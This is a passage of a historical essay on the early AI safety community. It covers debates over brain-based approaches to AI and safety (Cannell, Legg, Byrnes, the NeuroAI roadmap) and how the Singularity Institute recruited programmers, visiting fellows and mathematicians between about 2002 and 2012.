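Hallquist answered that you can't learn how each area is wired by counting the areas. The genome also doesn't contain everything that goes into a brain. In normal mammals the visual cortex develops alternating stripes of cells for the left and right eye, but these don't form in animals that grow up in the dark. He also doubted that a compact design has to contain deep insights. If Microsoft ordered its programmers to make Windows as small as possible, they would find many clever ways to reuse code but learn little about building a more powerful operating system. One commenter disagreed, citing a real project to fit an operating system and office software into 20,000 lines of code, which had become more flexible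 as it shrank. Yudkowsky joined in only to defend the point about junk DNA.

The post was popular and readers argued about its details at length, so neuroscience was hardly taboo. Hallquist worried that neuroscientists outside the community might come across the Hanson debate first, decide that people concerned about AI didn't know what they were talking about, and leave. No one can count how many left for this reason.

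Other members thought safety itself required neuroscience. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, and that the AI should work this out for itself. Around 2010 one commenter pointed out that the AI would have to do neuroscience to discover how human brains arrive at decisions and values. Human researchers could do the same work more slowly, and could start at once. The commenter predicted that a research community would have a neuroscience-based draft of human values before AGI came close. That didn't happen, and the commenter later called it a path not taken.

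*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) raised a more fundamental objection, that LessWrong had taken its picture of the brain from evolutionary psychologists, who saw the mind as a collection of inborn modules, each built for a task such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Jacob Cannell thought the evidence now favoured the view that the cortex is a general learning machine that acquires nearly all its skills from experience. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the area of cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the line detectors typical of visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in visual cortex.

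The size of the genome also supports this case. Its 750 megabytes are 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, the genome would be too small to describe them all by a factor of about 17,000. Genes can specify the brain's general plan and learning rules, but most of the rest has to come from experience. Yudkowsky had interpreted the same 750 megabytes as containing a thousand insights.

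A critic replied that specialised brain regions appear in the same places in nearly everyone, that damage to one of them can permanently destroy a single skill, and that many animals can do complicated things within hours of birth. The critic also remarked that somebody always claims the brain works like whatever AI technique is fashionable. Cannell answered that damage to a computer also damages the software on it, whether or not that software was preinstalled, and that small, short-lived animals benefit from being born with more abilities because they have less time to learn.

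Cannell was clearly right about where AI was going. He expected most of an AI's abilities to come from general learning algorithms, large networks and the right data, with little design by hand. For safety, he concluded that "control over training" was the natural way to control the result. His account describes the work of the main AI companies in 2026 far better than *Levels of Organization* does. This doesn't show that he was right about the brain, because a language model can learn almost everything from data even if the cortex doesn't.

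### Shane Legg's route through neuroscience

Shane Legg moved from the theory of ideal agents to brain research around the time of these arguments. He had trained in mathematics in New Zealand and worked as a software engineer before starting a PhD in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter in 2003. Hutter had invented AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect learner. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it. Legg finished his PhD in 2008, won a $10,000 Singularity Institute prize, and became a postdoctoral researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London. There he came to think that the brain could supply what the theory left out. In *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, Legg (2010)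 told an Oxford audience that neuroscience now offered useful design insights for AGI.

Later that year he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, who had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and Mustafa Suleyman. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, suggests that optimism about brain-inspired AI peaked with the company's 2013 program for playing Atari video games. The program stored its experiences and rehearsed them later, somewhat as the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, replays past events. It also learned from its own surprise, using a version of the rule

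δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the program's estimate of the reward it will get from its current situation onward, r is the reward for its next move, s′ is the situation that move leads to, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, the result was better than expected and the program raises its estimate. Some of the brain's dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely matches δ.

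Legg's career shows that someone with excellent training in theory thought neuroscience was worth a year or two of his time, and that the combination was useful for building AI. It can't show that neuroscience made the difference, because he already had the mathematics, the programming and the doctorate, and most people who pass through a neuroscience unit don't go on to found an AI company. His career is also weak evidence about safety. In an interview with a LessWrong member, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, but said that abstract work on making it safe would be very shaky until people better understood what an AGI would look like. According to MDWiki's *Jan Leike*, Legg did later collaborate at DeepMind with Leike, who worked on safety.

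DeepMind's early years support one part of Yudkowsky's argument about emulation. People built impressive AI using ideas from the brain while nobody was close to copying a human brain. He didn't foresee that brain-inspired AI would then lose its lead. Marblestone recounts that by about 2020, many researchers had accepted that simple methods with huge amounts of data and computing power worked better than designs borrowed from biology. The transformer, the type of network behind language models, uses few ideas from the brain.

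### Steven Byrnes and the brain's reward signals

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who started blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019, has done the most to keep brain-based safety research going. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) expects language models to level off, and AGI to come eventually from somebody reverse-engineering or reinventing the learning algorithm of the cortex. Before anyone builds such a machine, he wants to know how to make it care about people.

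Marblestone explains Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and starts with almost no knowledge. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by evolution, and it sends rewards and other signals that determine what the learning part learns. The theory has to explain how people can feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, since no inborn circuit can contain the idea of a scientist.

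Byrnes's answer is that some circuits in the learning part learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. In his account of laughter, an inborn circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects a little danger and no serious threat, as in tickling. A predictor circuit learns which of the baby's thoughts tend to come before a laugh. As the child's ideas become more abstract, the predictor comes to recognise more abstract situations, and eventually an awkward remark at dinner can trigger the same inborn circuit. Researchers have found circuits for laughter in tickled rats, and a 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the steering regions, where the theory requires complicated inborn machinery. The details of the theory remain unproven.

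If Byrnes is right, the cortex learns nearly everything, as Cannell thought, but kindness still depends on specific machinery that evolution built, as Yudkowsky thought. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes illustrates this with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

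In the last post of the series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety: Conclusion*, which he revised in January 2026, Byrnes rates research programmes out of five stars. Working out which signals underlie human social instincts gets five. Working out how the brain's learning algorithm works gets "negative 5 stars", because he wants people to know how to use such an algorithm safely before they know how to build it. He believes neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on the learning algorithm and almost none that directly address the reward signals. Checking his own claims about the brain gets only three stars, partly because it comes too close to the learning algorithm. These ratings are much better advice than a general warning about the dangers of brain research, since a student can use them to choose a laboratory.

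The research hasn't produced a solution yet. Byrnes compared his work in 2025 to wading through mud, and wrote that both of his plans for aligning a brain-like AI had severe problems. One plan is to give the AI something like human social instincts, but he fears these instincts produce good behaviour only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power.

The value of the programme also depends on what kind of AI comes next. Marblestone concedes that if language models can reach general intelligence without continual learning, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. Byrnes admitted in December 2025 that language models hadn't levelled off, and a year later they still haven't. He can reply that none has founded a company and grown it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, which is his example of what they lack. It makes sense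 for a few people to prepare for the possibility that he is right, but not many do. He estimates that about $150 million a year is spent on AGI safety, and that well under 1% of it goes to technical alignment work on anything other than language models.

### The NeuroAI roadmap and interpretability

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that because humans cope well with unfamiliar situations, usually explore without fatal accidents, and can cooperate, researchers might learn from the brain how to build machines that do the same. The Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience, released the roadmap, and Marblestone was one of its fourteen authors. The roadmap assesses seven proposals, including simulating brains in fine physical detail, training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, and inferring the brain's reward signals, which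 is close to what Byrnes does.

In a summary for LessWrong, Mineault and colleagues acknowledged that people wage war and favour their own kind, that copying the wrong features of the brain could increase risk, and that neuroscience had moved far too slowly to influence AI. They estimated a doubling time of 5.2 years for recording neurons with electrodes, 1.6 years for recording them with imaging, and 6 to 10 months for the computing power behind AI. At those rates, over five years electrode recording would roughly double, imaging would grow about ninefold, and AI computing would grow 64-fold to 1,000-fold. They hoped that heavy investment would close the gap. Two years later, it is hard to point to a widely used safety method that came out of brain recordings.

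Some people see new risks in the same technology. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety*, an outline for a short talk, mentions a 2026 experiment in which signals from electrodes on a person's scalp improved a transformer's performance by changing which words it attended to. The speaker asks whether brain-inspired AI will bring the gains that Mineault and colleagues hope for, or whether linking brains to AI will just give regulators more to track.

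Neuroscientists have had a more obvious influence through interpretability, which was also one of the roadmap's seven proposals. The work resembles neuroscience with most of the practical obstacles removed. A researcher can record every unit in an artificial network, switch any of them off, and rerun the same input as often as necessary. Methods also carry over, including the principal component analysis that Lu and colleagues applied to language models. Sohl-Dickstein (2025), in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, told an audience at MIT that their skill in "understanding how thinking systems think" was very relevant to AI, and that they should apply it to the models. He works at Anthropic and did his doctorate at a centre for theoretical neuroscience, so his advice was close to his own path, and he admitted that it also reflected his own interests.

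Jan Kirchner took a similar path. He studied the developing visual cortex and joined OpenAI's alignment team (Offspring Podcast, *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*), then moved to Anthropic, where he works on alignment (Foresight Institute, *Jan Kirchner*). Before that, he and another brain scientist wrote *Brain enthusiasts in AI safety*, a guide for students like themselves. They looked up the education of the people who posted most often on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research, and found that nearly all had degrees in computer science, physics or mathematics.

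The two of them couldn't tell whether this was because the problem needs such people or because the first members had those backgrounds and attracted similar people, so they wrote a set of recommendations for each possibility. If the problem is mainly technical, a neuroscientist should learn programming and the mathematics, and should accept that knowledge of the brain won't be enough. If the field's make-up is an accident of its history, there may be easy and valuable projects that nobody has noticed, and spending too long on retraining would be a waste. Interpretability suits both sets of recommendations, because a neuroscientist's habits are useful there but the work also requires a good deal of programming.

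### Whether to do a neuroscience PhD

This doesn't make a neuroscience doctorate a good route into AI safety, and people who know the subject well have advised against it. When a student asked on the EA Forum about a neuroscience PhD as preparation for work on human values, a psychology professor replied that neuroscience had mostly found where in the brain things happen and had added little about what happens or why. He said psychologists had studied values directly, but acknowledged that neuroscience had more prestige and was easier to fund.

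Another respondent said that paying someone to fill in a short survey about moral choices costs about $5, while an hour in a brain scanner costs about $500 and yields messy data from one person. That favors surveys for studying moral opinions, but it matters less for Byrnes's questions, because no survey can reveal what the hypothalamus computes. Byrnes himself has no neuroscience PhD, though, and doubts that one would have taught him the theoretical framework he uses. He also warns against choosing a project as a compromise between AI safety and what a thesis committee will accept. He tried this early on, and thinks he did far more good by blogging in his spare time.

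The same respondent did see one good reason to apply. Computer science departments were turning away strong candidates, while neuroscience professors were desperate for students who could program. A student could join a neuroscience laboratory, fit models to data others had collected, and leave with much the same training as a computer scientist. This could work very well for someone going into interpretability, though the benefit would come from the computing training rather than the neuroscience.

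Vael Gates, whose advice the respondent recommended, earned a neuroscience PhD at Berkeley, working on mathematical models of how people collaborate, according to Stanford HAI's *Vael Gates* (2021). Gates then set out to study what AI researchers thought about risk, and later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that supports machine learning researchers interested in safety, according to FAR.AI's *Vael Gates*.

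## Who was encouraged to apply: the programmer page of about 2002 and the fellowship call of 2009

A newcomer to AI safety had to decide whether to offer help at all before choosing between neuroscience and programming. The institute published two documents relevant to that decision, about seven years apart. Several capable readers concluded from the first, a page for would-be programmers, that the institute had no use for them. In the second, a call for visiting fellows, the institute urged people to write in even if they doubted their own ability.

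### "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer"

Yudkowsky's page for programmers appeared on SL4's wiki. A LessWrong member later dated it to about 2002. It is probably no older than that, because Yudkowsky refers in it to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as already online. It was certainly up by May 2004, when Emerson (2004) linked to it under the title "Team member requirements" in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin.

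Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, quotes a central passage in which Yudkowsky describes a trade-off between the depth of the AI theory, the length of the project, the number of people it needs, and how clever they have to be. He thought the institute's theory was deep enough that a few people might manage, but they would "have to be brilliant". The theory was supposed to be the easy part, which anyone capable of the practical work should pick up almost at the first attempt. But picking it up quickly didn't prove that a reader was good enough, because he also knew people who had understood *Levels of Organization* straight away, and could fill the gaps in an explanation from a few hints, and still weren't good enough to work on an AI project.

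The rest of the page was similar, judging by 2009 comments on Anna Salamon's call for fellows. One commenter recalled several pages on how the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough, followed by a statement that the team would probably work in Java, a common language for business software. He couldn't tell whether this was a joke. People who weren't geniuses could give money or try for one of a limited number of places for lesser programmers.

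These demands make some sense given the plan to have a tiny team write a seed AI, since a weak programmer who introduced a subtle error could do far more harm than an unfilled position. The institute also had a policy of not starting such a project until it had proved that the result would be good for humanity, and the theory needed for that proof was unfinished. Emerson reported that, as of May 2004, the team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky.

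The institute also couldn't have paid many people. Its donor list for March and April 2004 shows $8,600 in single gifts and $280 a month from five regular donors. It was trying to raise up to $20,000, half of it in matching gifts, to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. The bulletin did ask for other help, including from designers, promoters and writers for a website timed to the release of the film *I, Robot*. But it had little for someone who wanted to do research and didn't feel brilliant.

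Others also saw AI as the work of very few people. In *Fwd*, Corwin (2005) forwarded to SL4 a discussion of AI design from a side list called "seedaiwannabees". Michael Wilson, a member of that list, favoured a single theorist who had studied the failures of "geniuses and fools alike" and doubted that a large team of programmers would add much.

### How readers took the page

The mention of Java set off a long argument in 2009. Some readers thought that a team of geniuses would write its own programming language, and others answered that the team would waste time rebuilding editing and debugging tools that already existed. The institute had already tried this with Flare, a language created under its auspices in 2001. According to the documentation Garfinkel quotes, Flare would solve problems that programmers couldn't realistically solve in any other language.

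Yudkowsky explained that he had wanted a fast, thoroughly tested language and was desperate to avoid C++. A careless C++ program can write past the end of its allotted memory and overwrite whatever comes next, and one commenter didn't want an AI to lose its main goal that way. In 2002 Yudkowsky had also expected the program to be much larger and coding to start within a few years, a forecast to which he now added "HAH!". By 2009 he thought that someone able to write an AI at all could write the code in C, because "AI is not a coding problem". He expected the hard parts to be the algorithms and getting the AI to prove things about its own code.

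He was right that most of the content wouldn't be code, although he didn't foresee that it would come from training. His remark also undermines his earlier page, which sorted people mainly by whether they were extraordinary programmers. Seven years later, he no longer thought programming was the main difficulty.

Several readers said that the page had put them off. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish LessWrong member, wrote that it gave the impression that the institute only wanted donors and programmers, and had discouraged him from thinking he could be useful. Nick Tarleton had the same impression. Another reader said the page always made him think of Reid Barton, who won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though he guessed that Yudkowsky had meant to set the minimum quite a bit lower. Another LessWrong member remembered the message as being that anyone with an IQ under 9,000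 should just send money, but admitted that the number was his own interpretation.

Yudkowsky replied that the page was for people who wanted to join "the Final Programming Team of the End of the World", and that it had never applied to everyone who wanted to work for the institute. He was certain it needed updating, but hadn't looked at it in a long while. He also said that Salamon, and the people around the institute's president Michael Vassar, were better at cooperating than he was, and could work with a much wider range of people. (If someone wrote to him personally, he added, it would help to mention a mathematics olympiad.)

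That is a fair account of what he intended, but for years people like Sotala had treated the requirements for this one job as the requirements for being any help, because the institute had no equally memorable page for good writers or competent organisers. The page also selected for confidence at least as much as for ability, because readers had to judge themselves. Someone who overrated his own brilliance would have felt invited, while an abler but more modest reader would have been put off.

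Sotala applied for a fellowship on the day he wrote his comment. He went on to write about AI risk for years, and he and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote a long survey of proposals for dealing with it. The page evidently didn't stop him, but it may have delayed him. Any readers it discouraged permanently weren't there in 2009 to say so.

### The call for visiting fellows

In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong members lived and worked together under the institute's auspices in a big house in Santa Clara, California. That December, Salamon invited more people to come at any time of year. The institute would cover room, board and, if needed, airfare, but no other stipend. She wrote that working with this group had felt like "learning to think".

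She asked for people who could get things done, were making a serious effort to be rational, and had a passion for reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Brilliance at mathematics or philosophy would earn bonus points, as would management experience, extraversion, a legal background, web design, or reliability at mundane tasks. She also wanted people who differed from the typical LessWrong member and might notice what the others had missed. The only programming she listed was explicitly for projects other than AI.

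The work had changed along with the requirements. Under the 2009 call, fellows could research decision theory and other "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", write academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI might improve, or help with LessWrong's wiki. The fellows in Santa Clara would not be building a seed AI, so an ordinary contributor couldn't do much damage. This explains much of the difference in tone between the two documents, although Salamon was clearly also a more welcoming recruiter.

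She knew of more than one brilliant person who hadn't contacted the institute for fear of not being good enough. "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it," she wrote, and told such people to let the institute be the one to say no. Her argument was that it costs very little to look at an extra application and a lot to miss a capable applicant. If reading an application costs c, a good fellow is worth V, and the chance that the applicant is good is p, then the institute gains from seeing the application whenever

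p × V > c, or p > c/V

Suppose it takes half an hour to read an email and a good fellow does 500 hours of useful work. Then an email is worth reading even if the applicant has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a good fellow. Most people who doubt themselves would put their chances higher than that. The calculation leaves out the applicant's time and disappointment, but a short email takes little effort. It also assumes that somebody reads the email and answers it.

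### Salamon's advice to an 18-year-old

One public response came from an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school and was about to take an equivalency exam. Until then he had thought of existential risk as an intellectual topic, and it had only just sunk in that people were working on it. He could go to community college or do a simple job, which he would have been content with. He read quickly and remembered a lot, but his mathematics was weak. He asked what skills he should develop to be useful to the institute in a few years.

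Salamon asked him, and anyone else who was serious and not already in touch, to email her, because in her experience people made much better decisions about this when they talked them over with others. She then answered in public for the benefit of silent readers, while telling him not to believe her general advice and to write to her about his own strengths and situation. The advice had four parts:

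- Work on rationality. This meant weighing confusing evidence fairly in spite of strong emotions, and then taking the conclusions seriously enough to act on them.
- Learn mathematics, physics or programming, or possibly analytic philosophy, because they teach useful habits of thought. Programming was perhaps the best choice, since it could also earn money.
- Learn people skills, such as tutoring, selling, managing, making friends and building teams.
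- Learn to keep track of details and finish things reliably. She also recommended regular exercise.

Unlike the programmer page, this advice hardly depends on a forecast of how AI would be built. A person who learned to program in 2010 because it teaches clear thinking and pays well got both benefits however AI turned out, and could move into machine learning later. They could also start right away, without first finding out whether they were a genius. The second item was particularly good advice for someone with no degree and no savings.

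The first is harder to use because an 18-year-old had no obvious way to find out whether he had become rational enough. Salamon warned that someone who thought as badly as 95% of the population could do more harm than good by acting on abstract conclusions about the future. She was right to put careful thinking before dramatic action. But a reader who had just got past the doubts the programmer page raised about his intelligence now had a new reason to wonder if he was in the top few per cent.

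She suggested learning the body language of social status from the pickup community (men who exchanged techniques for attracting women), "among other places". A reader immediately asked where the other places were. The pickup community was an odd example for a list meant to widen the range of applicants, and mentioning it can't have made the institute more inviting to women.

Another member thought that people should discuss their interest in public first and move to email only for personal matters. That way, shy readers would learn from questions they hadn't dared to ask, and seeing many applicants would encourage others to apply. Anyone can still read Salamon's four paragraphs, but a private conversation can take account of someone's savings, family and talents.

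The 18-year-old doesn't appear to have published an account of what he did next.

### Fellows and unanswered emails

Two people who had taken part in the summer of 2009 recommended the experience in the thread. One was a software developer from Sweden who had used his holiday to spend five weeks there. He had worried beforehand that he wouldn't be talented enough. He worked on the website for the institute's annual conference, on several papers, and on The Uncertain Future, a web tool that calculated the implications of people's probabilities for various events. He didn't claim to be as talented as the others, but thought he had the focus to keep hacking away at a project. He most regretted reading the forum silently for so long before getting in touch.

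He was writing from the institute's house, where he had returned while looking for a programming job nearby. He seemed to have found one, and planned to give away part of his salary and stay close to the institute's projects. The other participant had also doubted whether he could contribute, and was now back as a volunteer, mostly writing. He found talking to people immersed in the ideas much more educational and motivating than following them online, and he praised the library.

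Both accounts come from people who liked the place enough to go back, so they are weak evidence about the average fellow. But they counter the fear Salamon was addressing. Both people thought they might not be good enough, yet they went, found useful things to do, and were welcome to return. The programmer page would not have led the Swedish developer to expect the tasks he did there.

Applicants could not count on a reply. Nineteen people had emailed by the time Salamon found one of their messages in the institute's spam filter. She apologised for not answering many of the others and promised a first response within about three days. An applicant who wrote on 10 January later reported hearing nothing. Elsewhere on LessWrong, a doctoral student in pure mathematics wanted to leave number theory for work on existential risk and needed only $15,000 to $20,000 a year to live on. The student said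 that several emails about the fellowship had gone unanswered. Another member blamed the spam filter and told the student to try again.

The institute was small, and nobody seems to have ignored these people deliberately. But the delays did the most damage to the applicants the call had tried hardest to reach. A confident person who hears nothing assumes the email got lost and sends another, but someone who already suspects they aren't good enough will probably take silence as the "no" that Salamon had asked them to wait for. An automatic acknowledgement, which one applicant more or less requested, would have solved much of this with almost no effort.

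### Trusting one's own judgement

Anyone who applied had to go against majority opinion, since most people in 2009 saw no serious danger in advanced AI. Timid applicants also had to let the institute judge their ability rather than rely on their own opinion of it. These are compatible, because someone who judges arguments well can still misjudge their own ability, but it isn't obvious when to trust one's own judgement and when to defer. Wei Dai, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued in the same thread about whether people should trust their own judgement over the majority's.

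There is a mathematical result behind this debate. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start from the same prior beliefs, and each one's current estimate is common knowledge between them, then their estimates must be equal. Dai wrote an explanation of the proof for LessWrong that same month. For a simple example, suppose that two people both start at even odds that some claim is true. One sees evidence four times as likely if the claim is true, and moves to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The other sees separate evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is false, and moves to 1 to 2, or 33%. If they then compare notes, both should multiply the two effects:

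4 × 1/2 = 2, so the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%

Neither person should stick to the original number, and they shouldn't simply split the difference either, which would give 57%.

Hanson has long held, including in work with the economist Tyler Cowen, that people keep disagreeing because nearly everyone believes they reason better than those who disagree with them. A good argument isn't enough to justify this belief, because cranks find their own arguments good too, so one also needs evidence of being more reliable than other people. Yudkowsky has consistently rejected deference to the majority as a general policy. He thinks someone who can see exactly where the usual reasoning goes wrong should follow the better reasoning, since a rule that made every crank defer would also make the one person who was right defer.

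The example suggests testing both views by counting separate pieces of evidence instead of people. If ten people independently examine a claim and each finds separate evidence that halves its odds, the odds fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the odds fall by a factor of 2. In 2009 most people had never examined the case for AI risk, so their lack of concern was weak evidence against it, which favours Yudkowsky. But the fifteen people in Santa Clara had mostly come to the subject through the same blog posts, so their agreement with him was much weaker evidence than fifteen independent opinions would have been. Hanson's demand for some outside evidence of reliability seems reasonable for a group like that.

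The LessWrong comments on *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, the follow-up call of May 2010, included a joking exchange about Clippy, an account that posed as an AI devoted to making paperclips. One member said he took Clippy seriously, and another objected that the account was obviously a gimmick. A third suggested that the sceptic should reconsider, because the believer had over 1,600 karma, the points that readers give for good posts. He also wondered how many exchanges it would take for Aumann's theorem to work. The sceptic replied that karma didn't measure rationality, and still thought it much more likely that the believer was running the account himself.

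### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

Newcomers still had to decide how far to trust Yudkowsky. In June 2022 Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that they shouldn't give his estimates of AI risk more weight than those of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky had recently published an essay suggesting that humanity was virtually certain to die, and Garfinkel worried that new members of the community were frightened mainly because Yudkowsky was.

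Garfinkel bases his case on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought the institute's team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a small team in a basement, with a few deep insights and little computing power, producing an AI that soon rewrote itself. He said it might plausibly raise economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel pointed out that progress since then had depended on huge amounts of data and computing power, which was closer to Hanson's position. That was still true in late 2026.

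He cites the programmer page as evidence that Yudkowsky overestimated how close his own theory was to producing an AI. This matters for judging the page as career advice, because its severity followed from the mistaken forecast that a few people would soon write the decisive program.

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples, that he hadn't properly read some of the works he criticised, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something. After a long discussion, he said he had shown that Yudkowsky made overconfident predictions, but conceded that he hadn't properly weighed this against Yudkowsky having developed many of the arguments and probably having thought about them for longer than anyone. He also said he might drop one example, about arguments that any rational AI would have to pursue a consistent set of goals. He didn't accept that the nanotechnology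 forecast was no more than a silly school essay, because few twenty-year-olds decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it.

Another AI safety researcher replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, because people with spotless records have mostly never made a large claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident and that readers should correct for it, but he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention. By that measure, he argued, Yudkowsky had done extremely well, since much of the community had moved towards his position over the previous decade. Garfinkel answered that originality and good calibration are different virtues. He said that by 2022 nearly everyone in the community already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the chance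 of disaster was nearer 5% or 99%.

How much that number matters depends on who is asking. Take Garfinkel's case of someone choosing between AI policy and biological policy, and suppose the risk of a catastrophic pandemic is 1%. If she could reduce either risk by the same proportion, she should choose AI at 5% and at 99% alike. If she is a virologist, and could reduce the pandemic risk by twenty times as large a proportion, the comparison is between

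20 × 1% = 20% and either 5% or 99%

so she should stay in biology on the lower estimate and leave it on the higher one. A student with no particular training can therefore get by with roughly the right direction, as Garfinkel's critic says. Someone who would have to abandon a valuable skill needs a good estimate, and has more reason to worry about overconfidence.

The critic's point that the community moved towards Yudkowsky is weaker than it looks, because many members had joined through his writing. It is stronger evidence when people who started as sceptics changed their minds. Garfinkel mentions Holden Karnofsky, who at first publicly dismissed AI risk and later wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

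The critic's rule gives good results when applied to the programmer page. A reader in 2004 who accepted only Yudkowsky's idea that AI goals were worth worrying about, and ignored his opinion of how few people could help, would have been right on both counts. This would have been difficult at the time, because Yudkowsky expressed both views with the same assurance. Sotala eventually did something like this, but only after other people had given him the impression that he might be of some use after all.

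## The advice to study mathematics and logic

By early 2013 the institute had stopped looking for the brilliant programmers it had wanted a decade earlier. Louie Helm, who worked there, had at first assumed that Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, but he wrote in *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (Helm, 2013) that it had turned out to be "mostly a math problem". When people asked him what to study, he now recommended mathematics and theoretical computer science, and his colleagues were giving much the same advice.

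### From programmers to mathematicians

The change began on LessWrong in 2010, when Vladimir Nesov, a forum member, put ten mathematics textbooks into *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*. The books started with an easy introduction to category theory, which studies patterns that recur across branches of mathematics, and ended with a graduate text on logic. Nesov said mathematics had helped him think about decision theory. He also admitted that reading textbooks was "something I know how to do, unlike how to make progress on FAI".

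A reader asked why the list contained no AI research, and whether any of these ideas had ever helped with vision, control or language. Nesov answered that the main mystery was what goal to give a Friendly AI, and that there was no point in learning to solve a problem efficiently before knowing which problem you wanted solved. In November 2011 he added a note that he no longer endorsed the list's scope, its emphasis or some of the books.

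In a 2011 interview with the mathematical physicist John Baez, Yudkowsky said that he himself planned to study more mathematics. He would finish a book on rationality, spend at least a year on mathematics, and then work on the decision theory of AI systems that modify themselves. When Baez asked why he wanted to study mathematics, Yudkowsky replied, "A sense of inadequacy." As a child he could see many answers without working for them, so he had never trained the way young competitors do. He had since watched his colleague Marcello Herreshoff prove in thirty seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour.

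Yudkowsky didn't expect the mathematics to be deep. He guessed that 95% of the difficulty would be in working out which theorem was true and worth proving. That makes it slightly odd to recruit olympiad medallists, who practise proving things that somebody else has chosen. But he also suspected that he would have to get better at proofs before he could tell which theorems mattered.

Muehlhauser turned this into public advice. Around the start of 2012 he wrote *So You Want to Save the World*, in which he said that the world "must be saved by mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers". He told most readers to donate money, and gave capable researchers a long list of open problems. Few of these problems were precisely stated, and he considered making them precise to be part of the work. He was encouraged by people who had turned vague ideas into mathematics, such as Claude Shannon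 with information, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with rational choice. These are good precedents, but they are all successes, so they don't show how often mathematicians have tried to make a vague idea precise and failed.

### Harry Potter and the olympiads

In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (June 2012), Muehlhauser gave three reasons for the institute to focus on young people: they were more open to radical ideas, they weren't yet entrenched in careers, and they were better at inventing new mathematics, because minds decline with age.

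Muehlhauser wrote that one of the institute's best tools for reaching them was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic scientifically. A surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it. Muehlhauser wanted to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading departments. He also planned to post copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of academic essays, to bright students, and to spend about $30,000 on SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for mathematically gifted teenagers. With more money, the institute would sponsor events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and arrange a series of conversations for promising students, so that each always had a "next person" to talk to.

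One reader worried that unsolicited books would make the institute look like a crank. Another replied that an Oxford University Press book looked respectable. Someone else pointed out that SPARC, which ran from 6 to 13 August, overlapped with the last days of three established mathematics camps and would have to compete with them for the same teenagers. Those camps also had better funding and experienced teachers, so another commenter suggested letting them do the teaching and approaching the students later. Muehlhauser answered that the camps didn't teach what SPARC taught or put the students in touch with the institute.

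Commenters objected most to the remark about age. One asked whether the institute would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, who was 60, and when it planned to drop Yudkowsky, who was already 32. Muehlhauser said the institute was targeting young people but wasn't closed to older ones. Another member cited a 1988 review of research on age and achievement. According to the review, mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of the peak, but the average quality of each contribution doesn't change. He then remembered that he had once written a post citing studies that found the opposite, that middle-aged scientists are the most productive, and said he felt silly.

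So the evidence for the third reason was poor. The other two reasons could justify starting with students, but they concern willingness to join, not ability. An established mathematician of 45 who read the post could reasonably have concluded that the institute didn't expect much from him.

A 20-year-old second-year mathematics student who was already convinced of the danger asked which textbooks to read and how to find out whether he could be a researcher. Muehlhauser referred him to Helm. When a young programmer asked for advice, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute needed plenty of help "besides elite young math/compsci talent". One reader took this as a dismissal and objected that professors don't tell students they are too stupid to contribute. Muehlhauser hadn't meant it as a dismissal, but readers who remembered the old programmer page may have been quick to take it that way.

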